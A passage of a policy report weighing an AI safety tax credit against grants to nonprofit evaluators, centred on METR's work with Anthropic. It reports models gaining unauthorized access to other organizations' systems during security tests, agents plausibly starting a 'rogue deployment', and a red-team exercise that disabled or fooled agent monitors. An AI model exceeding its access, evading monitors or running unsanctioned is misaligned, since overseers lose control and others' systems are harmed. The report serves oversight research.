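The table assumes that each version produces the same $5 million of new research, which overstates the effect of the first. If a company spends an extra $1 million this year, a credit on the increase pays it $250,000. But next year's baseline is then $1 million higher, so the company gets $250,000 less. It gains only the use of the money for a year. At the 8.6 percent discount rate that the Congressional Budget Office uses for drug companies, this is worth about $20,000, so the effective rate of the 25 percent credit is about 2 percent.

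Congress's first research tax credit, enacted in 1981, paid companies 25 percent of their research spending above the average of the previous three years. Critics soon noticed that a company's spending in one year raised its baseline and so reduced its later credits. Congress changed the formula in 1989. The Congressional Research Service concludes that the present credit, which is still meant to reward increases, is no better at targeting new research than a flat credit on all research spending would be.

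The table may also make the second version look less cost-effective than it is, because it assumes that a company offered a 25 percent discount does only about 4 percent more research. The Congressional Research Service cites older studies in which research spending rose by about 1 percent for each 1 percent fall in its cost, and newer ones in which it rose by 2 to 4 percent. Even on the older estimate, the government would spend $36 million to get about $29 million of extra research from the developer, or $1.25 per dollar of extra research. But these studies cover ordinary commercial research, and the British evidence suggests that firms with plenty of cash respond less than firms without it.

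Because the credit depends on the previous year's spending, a developer that spent $120 million last year gets nothing if it spends $119 million this year, but about $30 million if it spends slightly over $120 million. This gives it a strong reason to spend the extra million. But a developer considering a single expensive experiment might delay it or spread it over several years, because a large increase this year would be hard to exceed next year. The condition hardly matters for companies that are growing very fast. Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew more than tenfold in a year, and its safety spending would probably have risen regardless of the tax law.

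### Deciding what counts as safety research

Britain's malaria relief was fairly easy to define because a tax inspector can usually tell which disease a drug is for. AI safety has no equally clear definition. Some of the eight areas in the American proposal cover work that any software company has to do. For example, a developer has to protect its customers' private data to keep their business, and research on how people work with AI is close to ordinary product design.

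The existing research credit's definition of qualifying research is not suitable for a safety credit. It covers only research that seeks technical knowledge useful for a new or improved product or process, whereas a safety credit is most valuable for research that a company has little commercial reason to do. It also excludes the social sciences, which could rule out some work on governance.

According to Narotzki, Eyal and Arbel's draft proposed starting with broad kinds of spending that an inspector can verify, such as alignment research, testing against attacks and training staff to design secure systems. The government would narrow the list as the field matured. They argued that waiting for perfect measures would only favour work on more powerful systems. Their argument is fair, but a broad initial list would subsidize a lot of work that companies already do, and those companies would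 then lobby to keep it on the list.

Much safety research also makes products better. A model that follows instructions reliably is both safer and easier to sell, and customers don't want a chatbot that strangers can trick into revealing secrets. Arbel acknowledges that models' scores on many safety tests rise with their general ability, so a company can present ordinary progress as progress on safety.

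As with drugs, a credit would mostly encourage research that is already close to paying for itself. If a safety project costs $100 million, a 25 percent credit means the company needs an expected benefit of only $75 million, including side benefits such as a better reputation. A project worth $80 million to the company would then go ahead, but one worth $20 million would need a credit of 80 percent. Some of the research that goes ahead may be very useful, but research on dangers that customers never notice would get little help.

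Requiring developers to publish has a similar drawback. It spreads useful methods to competitors, which is good for the public but makes the research less valuable to the company that paid for it. Arbel suggests letting developers patent safety methods but requiring them to license the patents to everyone at modest rates. The inventor would earn something, though competitors might adopt the methods more slowly than if they were free.

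Arbel's main precedent is the Orphan Drug Act's credit for trials of drugs for rare diseases. Regulators have approved hundreds of such drugs since Congress passed the act in 1983. He argues that drug companies already had enough money, and that the credit changed what they spent it on. He thinks a safety credit could likewise influence where a research director assigns the next team of engineers. But many of those drugs have paying customers, so their success is weak evidence that a credit would work for research that has none. Britain's tax relief for malaria research is at least as good a precedent, and it attracted few claims.

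### Relabelling and audit

The obvious way to abuse the credit is to relabel existing work. A developer that reclassified $40 million of its ordinary model testing as safety research would gain $10 million at the 25 percent rate without doing anything new. It could even meet the condition on the previous year's spending by relabelling a little more work each year.

Arbel doubts that companies would abuse a tax credit for safety research. He argues that they already have every reason to invest in more powerful systems, so it would be irrational to risk their reputations on elaborate schemes to divert a modest subsidy. He seems to overlook relabelling, the easiest kind of abuse. A company can describe its existing spending as safety research without diverting any money, and its tax advisers would probably regard that as their job. The relabelling that followed China's tax cut suggests that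 the risk is real.

Developers would be especially tempted to understate their past spending in the first year. The government would need to know how much each developer had spent on safety the year before, when the definition of safety spending did not yet exist. Each developer would have to work out this baseline from its own records, and would benefit from a low figure.

Publishing the results is a partial safeguard. Haykel points out that outsiders could read the research and judge whether the credit was paying for anything worthwhile. They could at least tell whether a company had produced serious work on alignment or only improvements to its chatbot. But they could not tell from a paper how much the research cost, and the most expensive part may be computing power that only the company can measure. OpenAI broke a promise to its safety team about computing power.

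Eyal-Cohen and Arbel also propose formal attestation and audits. Arbel's 2025 summary of *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future* adds that the IRS already has experience checking research claims and could require detailed safety records and use the industry's own benchmarks. Narotzki worries that tax officials lack the technical knowledge and would need extensive retraining or help from outside experts. Americans for Responsible Innovation would let tax officials consult the government's standards institute and its consumer protection agency.

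Staffing may be a smaller problem than Narotzki fears, since there are only a handful of frontier developers. The government could send a few specialists to examine each claim every year, which it could never do for the ordinary research credit. Those specialists would have a harder time deciding whether a company had done each project for safety or for its customers, since it would often have done the work for both.

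### Developers without taxable profit

A tax credit is of little immediate use to a company that owes no tax. Anthropic reported an operating loss of $567 million for the third quarter of 2026, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second, and mainly blamed expensive short-term contracts for computing power. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company had also lost $693 million over the first half of the year. Its operating loss for the nine months was therefore about $1.26 billion. capefearadvisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* gives OpenAI's reported operating loss for 2025 as $20.92 billion.

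These losses make it likely that both companies would have to wait to use a large credit. They do not prove that either company paid no tax, because taxable profit is calculated differently from the profit in a company's accounts. Under the existing research credit, a company can use credits to cover only about 75 percent of its tax bill. It can carry unused credits back one year or forward up to twenty. At the same 8.6 percent discount rate, a $30 million credit that a developer could not use for five years would be worth about $20 million today.

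An ordinary credit would therefore favour developers like Google, whose parent company makes large profits from advertising. Haykel suggests making the credit refundable, so that the government pays cash to a company that owes no tax, or letting that company sell the credit to one that does. Britain offered small firms a cash option in its malaria relief, but at about half the value. A fully refundable credit would treat all developers equally, though the government would then be paying them without choosing the research.

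The larger doubt is whether a $30 million tax credit would change anything at a company the size of Anthropic, which had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September 2026, according to Nolan. The tax credit is about 0.2 percent of one quarter's revenue, and a research director might never hear about it unless the finance department added the saving to the safety team's budget. Congress could require this, but the proposal does not mention it.

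### Tax subsidies with no safety conditions

Developers already receive large tax subsidies for research. A 2025 law lets them deduct the full cost of research in the United States in the year they spend the money, instead of over five years. They can also claim the general research credit, which the Congressional Research Service estimates is worth 8.2 percent of additional spending on average. The Joint Economic Committee of Congress notes that the same law restored full immediate deductions for equipment, which matters to companies that buy a lot of computer chips.

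Safety research can also qualify for these subsidies if it passes the tests, but most of the money will go to the kind of research companies spend the most on. Suppose a developer spends $120 million on safety and fifty times as much, $6 billion, on making its models more capable, which is within Eyal-Cohen and Arbel's range. If all of the $6 billion qualified for the general credit at 8.2 percent, the subsidy would be about $490 million, compared with $30 million from the new safety credit. Much of the $6 billion would not qualify, however, because the general credit excludes buildings and most equipment.

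Whether the research credit should cover rented computing power is disputed. Companies can claim it for renting someone else's computers, but not for a computer of which they are the "primary user", a rule meant to stop them from renting their own machines back to themselves. AI developers often reserve large blocks of a cloud provider's data centre, which may make them the primary user. In June 2026 OpenAI asked the Treasury to change the rule. Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI's Call for Modernized R&D Credit Rule Makes Perfect Sense* (2026) supports the request as long as the provider really owns and runs the equipment. The change would help safety researchers who need a lot of computing power, but it would help everyone else at the company much more.

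In October 2025 Lehane (2025), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, also wrote to the White House science office asking for Congress to extend the tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres, AI server production, and parts for the electricity grid. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Asks US to Expand Chips Tax Credit to AI Data Centers* (2025) gives the rate as 35 percent. With the extension, a company that spent $1 billion on a data centre could save up to $350 million in tax, as much as from a 25 percent credit on $1.4 billion of safety research.

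The letter argues that this would attract private investment and help the United States compete with China, but it offers no safety research in exchange. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Tax Subsidy Efforts Amount to Silicon Valley Socialism* (2025) notes that data centres already get state and local tax breaks, and argues that Congress should attach conditions to any federal support, including the right to take the money back. Its suggested conditions cover jobs, energy and openness about other subsidies, but Congress could add safety research. That would avoid the cost of a separate credit, and a developer would have much more to lose by breaking a condition on a $350 million subsidy than on a $30 million one.

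## Nonprofit AI safety organizations: their money, access and influence

Some nonprofits already do AI safety research without a tax credit. Like PDPs, they raise money for work that benefits the public, and they need things that only companies can give them. The closest parallel is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), which tests whether developers might lose control of the most capable AI models. In 2026 METR spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data, and Anthropic then stopped METR from publishing most of the evidence that METR found most useful.

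### Research groups and funds

LawZero and FAR.AI do research themselves. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 with about $30 million from donors. It is trying to build an AI system that explains and predicts things but has no goals of its own, partly to guard against systems that have goals. FAR.AI, a California nonprofit founded in 2022, looks for weaknesses in existing models and holds conferences for other researchers.

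The Alignment Project and the AI Safety Fund fund outside research. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million from governments, philanthropies and companies, including Anthropic. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier developers, announced the AI Safety Fund in October 2023 with just over $10 million from its members and several philanthropists. These launch figures don't reliably indicate current budgets.

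None of the four works quite like a PDP, which decides what product it wants and then directs outside laboratories until it has one. The two funds are closer to ordinary grant-makers, and LawZero and FAR.AI employ their own researchers. Like PDPs, the funds combine public, philanthropic and company money. But an AI developer that contributes to a safety fund is helping to pay for research into the dangers of its own products, whereas a drug company that helps DNDi did not cause the disease being treated.

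### METR's budget and donors

Impala's *MODEL EVALUATION AND THREAT RESEARCH INC*, an entry in a database of nonprofits, gives METR's reported annual budget in 2025 as around $8.2 million. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, according to its *Updates*. That is more than eight times the 2025 budget and slightly more than MMV received for neglected-disease research in 2023, although donors may pay the $71 million over several years.

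METR lists many donors on its website, including the Audacious Project (which raises money for large charitable projects), Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, the Pew Charitable Trusts and people from the trading firm Jane Street. The UK AI Security Institute also supports it, and METR earns a small part of its income by advising the European Union's AI Office on how to assess the risk of losing control of AI. METR takes no money from AI companies, but it accepts large amounts of free tokens, the units of text by which developers charge for model use.

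Other nonprofits rely much more on one donor. Epoch AI, which measures trends in AI, publishes its larger grants. Its *Funders* page lists $22.7 million from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving in October 2026 for general support, $2.7 million in March for tracking data centres and $600,000 in July for computing. The July grant is a useful precedent because the donor paid for computing that a nonprofit might otherwise have to ask a developer for.

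No survey of AI safety funding is as thorough as G-FINDER, so any total is rough. METR's commitments and Epoch AI's three grants come to about $97 million in 2026. Much of Epoch AI's work is not strictly about safety, but the sum leaves out LawZero, FAR.AI, both funds and dozens of smaller groups. New money for all nonprofits in 2026 was probably over $100 million and could have been several times that, which would put it in the same range as the roughly $300 million that PDPs received in 2023. That is still very little compared with the revenue of the companies these nonprofits study. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in $97 million in about half a day.

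### What an evaluator needs from a developer

A PDP needs a company's compounds and the right to use them. METR similarly needs access to models that the public cannot use yet, because developers use their strongest systems internally before releasing them. It also needs records of how staff use those systems, computing power to run its tests, time with employees who can explain the data, and permission to publish.

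METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. The companies also described how they used and monitored AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own.

METR examined whether such agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission. It concluded that they could plausibly start a small one but could not make it very hard to shut down. It expected that to change within months as models improved.

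Some of the evidence came from inside Anthropic, where a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking the monitors that check agents for misbehavior. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes how the researcher, playing an AI model, disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But a real model would have to plan such an attack in its chain of thought, and monitors able to read the researcher's notes would have caught the researcher almost immediately. METR could not have learned either fact by testing a public model. In October 2026, METR published results from a similar exercise at OpenAI, which it carried out with an employee of Redwood Research, another nonprofit.

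METR had better terms for the four-company study than for earlier work, when companies could review some of its reports and their approval was required. This time the companies had no right to approve the report as a whole, but they could still remove non-public information about themselves, and any of them could leave the study without METR disclosing it. Readers therefore cannot know whether a fifth company took part and left after seeing the results.

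METR admits with unusual frankness that its need for good relations with the companies influenced the design of the study and made it reluctant to contest redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to the main question. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, which is a loss because governments and customers would benefit from knowing which developer is the most careless.

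A PDP with a permanent licence is in a stronger position than METR, because it can keep developing the product if the company loses interest. METR has access to a model only for the length of the project, and has to ask again when the company trains the next one.

### The October review

Anthropic regularly publishes a risk report arguing that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR reviews parts of these reports, and on 20 October 2026 it published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). A misaligned model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic had argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from such models was low as of July.

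METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mostly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. This is limited reassurance, because capabilities are growing quickly. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

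METR's reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the risk report, and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to cut any part of the review or block it. It made no cuts, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But the internal report contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Outsiders know this but do not know what the examples were.

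### The November assessment

METR had much more access for its next project. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started to give a METR team "employee-like access". Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to the project between 12 August and 29 October. They interviewed Anthropic employees about fifteen times and studied internal data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI. It also reports that Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

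METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. If AI builds better AI, progress could become too fast for anyone to check that each new model is safe. The assessment concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

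The main public evidence is an index that combines a model's scores on many tests. Anthropic's scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR thought that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, which would exaggerate the speed-up, or that other developers might tune their models more closely to the tests.

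METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration. If the old rate of progress is 1 and the new rate is 2, then without AI's help the rate would be

1 + 0.2 × (2 − 1) = 1.2

On that guess, AI itself accounts for most of the change, and more computing power and staff account for the rest. METR called this judgement substantially uncertain.

Anthropic has promised to act on these figures. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes a threshold in the company's safety policy. Anthropic reaches it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. An estimate of 1.9 with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8 doesn't establish whether the rate of progress has doubled, because the interval includes values both below and above 2.

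In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR could compare this with the private version of the same report. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version put the central estimate just below two. In it, Anthropic considered the estimate more likely too high than too low, but thought it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement was not false, but it made the company look further from its own threshold than its private analysis did, and only someone with access to both versions could have noticed the difference.

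### What Anthropic withheld

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the November assessment. It let METR publish its overall conclusions about risk but removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to METR, Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help competitors move faster. METR had the right to tell readers that Anthropic had made cuts and whether its conclusions depended on the removed material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

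The access and the publication terms changed from one project to the next:

| Project | What METR saw | What the company could do | What it removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-company study, early 2026 | Internal models and answers to METR's questions | Redact its own information or leave silently | Some details, few of them important |
| Misalignment review, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal risk report | Redact or block the review | Nothing |
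| Acceleration assessment, November 2026 | Internal data and interviews over eleven weeks | Redact non-public information | Most of the key evidence |

A review with no redactions can still be less open than a redacted one. Anthropic had little to cut from the October review because METR had seen only one document. Although far more is missing from the November assessment, METR learned far more and was able to say so.

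Anthropic has a fair reason for the cuts. Details of how a leading company speeds up its research would help its rivals go faster, which could make AI more dangerous. But the cuts also protect Anthropic's commercial secrets, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, so an outsider cannot tell how many of them were for safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, regrets that they include the analysis of what might slow progress, one of the most important parts of the question. He accepts the redactions as a condition of getting the report at all, but also backs the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the rest.

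Readers therefore have to decide how far to trust METR. Its staff had not expected much acceleration, according to Mowshowitz, so they do not seem to have been looking for it. They also published a conclusion that was awkward for the company. However, METR wants to be invited back, and the published evidence supports its estimate only loosely. Its judgement deserves considerable weight, but nobody outside the company can check it.

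### How developers and the public use the findings

Developers sometimes change their behaviour because of a review. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier risk report in which Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but thought the evidence was inadequate, because Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report, and METR published its original review alongside an updated one so that readers could see what had changed.

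Preparing for an outside reviewer can also improve a company's own search for problems. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that before METR had analysed anything, staff collecting material it had requested found a fourth incident in transcripts the search had missed. Anthropic then widened its search to some 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

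METR's longest-lasting influence may be on company policy. In 2023 it promoted the idea that developers should decide in advance which safeguards they will need once a model reaches a given level of ability. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and several others have since published such policies. It is hard to know how many would have done so anyway.

Published work reaches people who have no access to the companies. The Associated Press reported the November estimate the day it came out, in a story that Scripps News ran as *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). METR's president, Chris Painter, had given the US Senate written testimony in September about incidents involving AI agents.

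The effect on Anthropic's own threshold is less clear. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published with the November assessment, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Five days later, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models, not what it had observed in current ones. METR's work may have hastened this statement, but Anthropic had already told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold before METR published.

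### Safeguards against donors and companies

METR has tightened its rules on donations. Barnes, its founder, once wrote that it was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, excluding senior decision-makers, if they made up less than half of its funding. It now refuses any donation made by employees of frontier developers or at their direction. This probably costs it a lot of money, since many rich people who care about AI safety work at these companies. METR also has a conflict-of-interest policy and promises to disclose any conflict it cannot remove.

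Because METR has many donors, it is better protected than Epoch AI against losing any one of them, a risk familiar to PDPs. But METR also depends on AI developers, which can withdraw access to their models, free tokens or staff time. Donors could pay for the tokens, but they can't replace the model access or the staff time. Working with several developers helps a little, because a company that shuts METR out while its competitors let it in will look as though it has something to hide.

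Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a nonprofit concerned with biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with others in October. Anthropic says that evaluators should be independent and own no shares in the company they assess. Having more evaluators would make one group's mistakes easier to catch. But a company that chooses among evaluators can favour the ones that give it less trouble.

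An evaluator needs staff who could earn far more at the companies it studies. Barnes said that recruitment was the main limit on METR's research, and that fundraising was one of the limits on recruitment because AI companies' pay had risen so fast. Some of the $71 million will presumably go to salaries.

METR also has to keep secrets, and it sorts information into six levels of confidentiality (METR, 2026). At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model or which company made it, and they use code names. METR (2026) reports that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March and used up a large amount of credit. In May, others probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection that METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information, and it has increased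 its spending on security. Still, a developer could reasonably worry about sharing its research data with a small nonprofit.

### Laws that require independent assessment

Companies have so far given evaluators access voluntarily. Anthropic and other developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but they could abandon that pledge more easily than a legal duty.

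Illinois has gone further, with a law signed in July 2026 that will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), calls it the first state law of its kind. Covered developers could no longer avoid scrutiny by declining to take part, which would remove the greatest weakness in METR's position. How much the audits reveal will depend on what auditors can see and publish. An auditor who reads only the documents a company has prepared would learn about as much as METR did for its October review.

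Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing personally, worries in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that people talk of "verifying" and "auditing" before the science can support it. An accountant can check a company's books against agreed rules, but nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. A model that scores well on an alignment test may have learned only how to pass the test. Cotra therefore wants companies to publish more of the evidence itself, so that other researchers can argue about it and work out better standards.

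Until such standards exist, a legal audit may mostly check whether a company has followed its own safety policy. That is worth doing, but it would not have shown whether Anthropic's research had doubled in speed. If developers pay for the audits, as companies pay for financial audits, METR will have to drop its rule against taking developers' money or leave the work to commercial firms.

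## Choosing between a tax credit and a nonprofit for AI safety

A government that wants more AI safety research could offer frontier developers a tax credit or give grants to independent nonprofits. A simple way to compare the two is by how much new research each public dollar buys. This ignores the quality of the research, but it shows which facts the choice depends on.

### New research per public dollar

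Suppose the government pays a credit at rate s on all of a developer's qualifying spending, and a share a of that spending is new, meaning that the developer would not have done it without the credit. Each dollar of spending costs the government s dollars and includes a dollars of new research. For the credit,

new research per public dollar = a ÷ s

A grant pays for the whole project, but some of it may replace money that other donors would have given. Let d be that share, and let m be the value of in-kind contributions, such as computing or staff time, that partners add for each dollar of funding. For the grant,

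new research per public dollar = (1 − d) × (1 + m)

The credit buys more new research if

a > s × (1 − d) × (1 + m)

Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes a 25 percent credit, so *s* is 0.25. The best evidence on *a* comes from *How effective are R&D tax incentives?* (Appelt, Bajgar and colleagues, 2025), which covers 19 OECD countries from 2000 to 2021. On average, $1 of tax relief led to about 60 cents of new research. At a 25 percent rate, 15 percent of the spending would be new.

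Frontier developers would probably respond less than the average firm. Appelt and colleagues found that small firms with modest research budgets responded strongly, while large firms that concentrate on research hardly responded. One likely reason is that large firms can more easily pay for the projects they want. *Effectiveness of R&D tax incentives in OECD economies*, an earlier VoxEU article by the same team, put the effect at 40 cents of research per euro of relief for firms with 250 or more employees. That would make *a* about 10 percent.

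These figures may be too pessimistic for a safety credit, because they measure a firm's total research. A safety credit would make safety research cheaper relative to other research, and a developer could respond by moving engineers and computers from other projects, as Arbel hopes. Guceri and Liu (2019), in *Effectiveness of Fiscal Incentives for R&D*, also found around $1 of new research per $1 of relief among medium-sized British firms. But on a tax return, moving staff into safety work would look much the same as relabelling the work they already do.

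There are no good figures for d. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s Alignment Project received more than 800 applications in its first round, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Many researchers evidently want more funding than they have, although some of those the project turned down presumably found funding elsewhere. A foundation that stepped back because the government was paying might also spend its money on other safety research, in which case little would be lost. A d of 30 percent seems reasonable, but it is a guess.

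Estimates of m from PDPs vary widely. DNDi's *2025 Financial Report* (2026) records in-kind contributions of €9.3 million in 2024 and €16.0 million in 2025, or 14 and 30 cents for each euro DNDi spent. The Swiss government's *Medicines for Malaria Venture* (2021) gives a much higher figure for MMV, $2.50 from drug companies for every dollar from funders. The Swiss figure includes money that companies put in alongside MMV's, while DNDi counts only contributions that its partners agree to declare and that an auditor could check. Some of DNDi's partners are public universities and health ministries, whose help also costs taxpayers money.

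AI nonprofits get similar help. According to the UK government, Amazon's cloud computing business offered the Alignment Project's researchers up to £5 million in computing credits, compared with total launch funding of about £15 million. An m of 0.2 is a cautious guess for a typical AI nonprofit.

| Case | Assumptions | New research per public dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Credit, developers respond like large firms | a = 10% | $0.40 |
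| Credit, average response | a = 15% | $0.60 |
| Credit, developers respond like medium-sized British firms | a = 25% | $1.00 |
| Grant that mostly replaces other donors | d = 60%, m = 0.1 | $0.44 |
| Grant, middle guess | d = 30%, m = 0.2 | $0.84 |
| Grant with as much company help as MMV gets | d = 30%, m = 2.5 | $2.45 |

Under the middle guess for the grant, the credit breaks even with the grant if 21 percent of the spending that developers claim is new, about twice the share that evidence on large firms suggests. If a is 10 percent and m is 0.2, the grant buys more new research unless at least two-thirds of the grant money replaces other funding. The grant therefore looks like the better choice, but the estimates overlap enough that better evidence could change the answer.

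The grant's advantage comes mostly from who gets the money. OECD researchers found that grants to companies and tax relief each led to about 1.4 euros of research per euro, counting small and large firms equally. Their newer data imply $1.80 of research for each dollar of direct support, but firms that already plan to do more research are more likely to apply for a grant. A company with plenty of cash might use a grant to pay for something it would have done anyway, while a nonprofit has fewer other ways to pay for its work.

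All these figures measure spending, which can grow faster than research. Developers and nonprofits hire from the same small group of specialists, so some of the extra money might go to higher salaries. VoxEU reports no sign that tax incentives raised researchers' wages across the OECD, but AI safety is a much smaller field, and METR already describes recruitment as the main limit on its research.

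### What the measure leaves out

If a dollar of tax credit buys 40 cents of new research and a dollar granted to a nonprofit buys 84 cents, research at a developer has to be about twice as useful per dollar for the credit to match the grant. It could be for some questions, since developers have the newest models and can act on a result immediately, but developers would also choose which questions to study.

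*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 39 percent were about improving the human feedback that developers use in training, and 24 percent were about interpretability, the attempt to explain what happens inside a model. Only one was about deliberately creating a misbehaving model to study the problem, and none were about the dangers of AI systems interacting with each other.

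That count is now over two years old. It also misses unpublished work, so Delaney and colleagues also considered what companies had to gain from each area, such as a better reputation, compliance with regulation or a more useful product. They expected three areas to remain neglected: models that misbehave on purpose, interactions between AI systems, and new kinds of AI that are safe by design. They left out methods for controlling a misaligned model, although they had found no company papers on that either. That seems to have been right, because by 2026 Anthropic was running monitors to catch misbehaving agents and had let METR attack those monitors.

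Another gap, according to *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moore and colleagues, 2025), is that companies concentrate on training and testing models before release and neglect the effects on users and society afterwards. A 25 percent discount would probably not change these priorities much. Nonprofits have biases too, since they may choose questions that appeal to donors or that they can answer without a developer's help. But a funder that sees a gap can offer a grant to fill it, whereas a tax credit pays for whatever qualifies.

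The two options are more evenly matched on publication. Companies may keep safety research private because it would help competitors or people trying to misuse a model, but Delaney and colleagues also mention that writing a paper is simply a lot of work. A tax credit that required publication could solve that last problem quite cheaply. A nonprofit can publish what it likes about public models, but when it depends on a company's private data, the company may remove the most important parts, as Anthropic did with METR's November assessment.

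### Testing the comparison with drugs

AI developers have commercial reasons to make their models safer, whereas no firm profits from curing sleeping sickness. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people prefer, began as a safety technique and also made chatbots more helpful. This commercial incentive is the best argument for a credit, although companies will do many such projects without one, which lowers a.

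Firms also have a weaker commercial motive for safety work when it delays a release. Americans for Responsible Innovation cites reports that OpenAI rushed the safety tests for GPT-4o in 2024 to stay ahead of competitors. After the launch, an internal analysis found that the model exceeded the company's own standard for harmful persuasion. Safety research that slows a release or has no value to customers is much more like research on sleeping sickness, which firms have little commercial reason to fund.

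Another difference is that the results of a drug trial remain useful for later patients, while a safety method that works on one model may fail on the next. Suppose a method costs $5 million to develop and $500,000 to check on each new model. If developers together release ten models a year, the checks cost as much every year as the original research. Developers have an advantage here because they can do this work while building each model. A nonprofit would need permanent staff and steady income, and PDPs have struggled to get grants that last even four years.

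But drugs do not always last either. Malaria parasites become resistant, so MMV set out to register a new drug every five years. And some safety research should outlast current models. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* argues for theoretical work that would still matter if today's main methods stopped working on more capable systems.

Grants are also slow. A drug takes about a decade to develop, but a new AI model may be out of date within months. The Alignment Project assessed every application, helped the best applicants improve their plans, and then sent full proposals to expert reviewers and a board. This process is careful, but a developer could have started work immediately and claimed a tax credit later.

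The fast pace of AI research does help donors, though, because they can find out within a year or two whether anyone uses a nonprofit's tests. DNDi's donors waited 15 years for its first new molecule. It therefore makes more sense to have nonprofits compete for money in AI safety than in drug development.

The comparison with drugs is weakest on access. A drug company loses very little by sharing an old compound it has no plans for, while an AI company that gives outsiders access to an unreleased model can expose its trade secrets. This risk favours research inside the AI company.

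Still, plenty of safety research does not need a developer's secrets. Delaney and colleagues think universities may be particularly well suited to interpretability, because researchers can improve its methods without the largest models. Strauss and colleagues argue that new monitoring software makes it more practical for developers to give outside researchers standardized access to data on how people use AI. They add that this would probably also require a "safe harbor", a legal protection from liability.

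Finally, regulators approve drugs, and governments or donors often buy them, but a safety method has no effect until a developer adopts it. The developer may refuse if the method makes a model slower or less capable. A company's own researchers can get their methods into its products more easily, and Arbel hopes that a credit would strengthen the people inside companies who already argue for safety. But working inside a company doesn't guarantee influence, as OpenAI showed when it disbanded its safety team.

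Good safety technology can spread slowly even when it is free. Arbel's favourite example of voluntary safety is the three-point seat belt, which Volvo made standard in 1959 and let its competitors copy. Such belts still took decades to become the norm, and American law did not require seat belts in new cars until nine years after Volvo's decision.

The best case for a nonprofit is that some of its work is useful without the developer's agreement. A convincing test showing that a model is dangerous can influence customers, investors and governments. Rewarding the nonprofit for such work is harder, though. DNDi received a share worth €39 million of the American priority review voucher for fexinidazole because a regulator had approved the drug. AI safety has no comparable approval that a government could use to decide when to pay.

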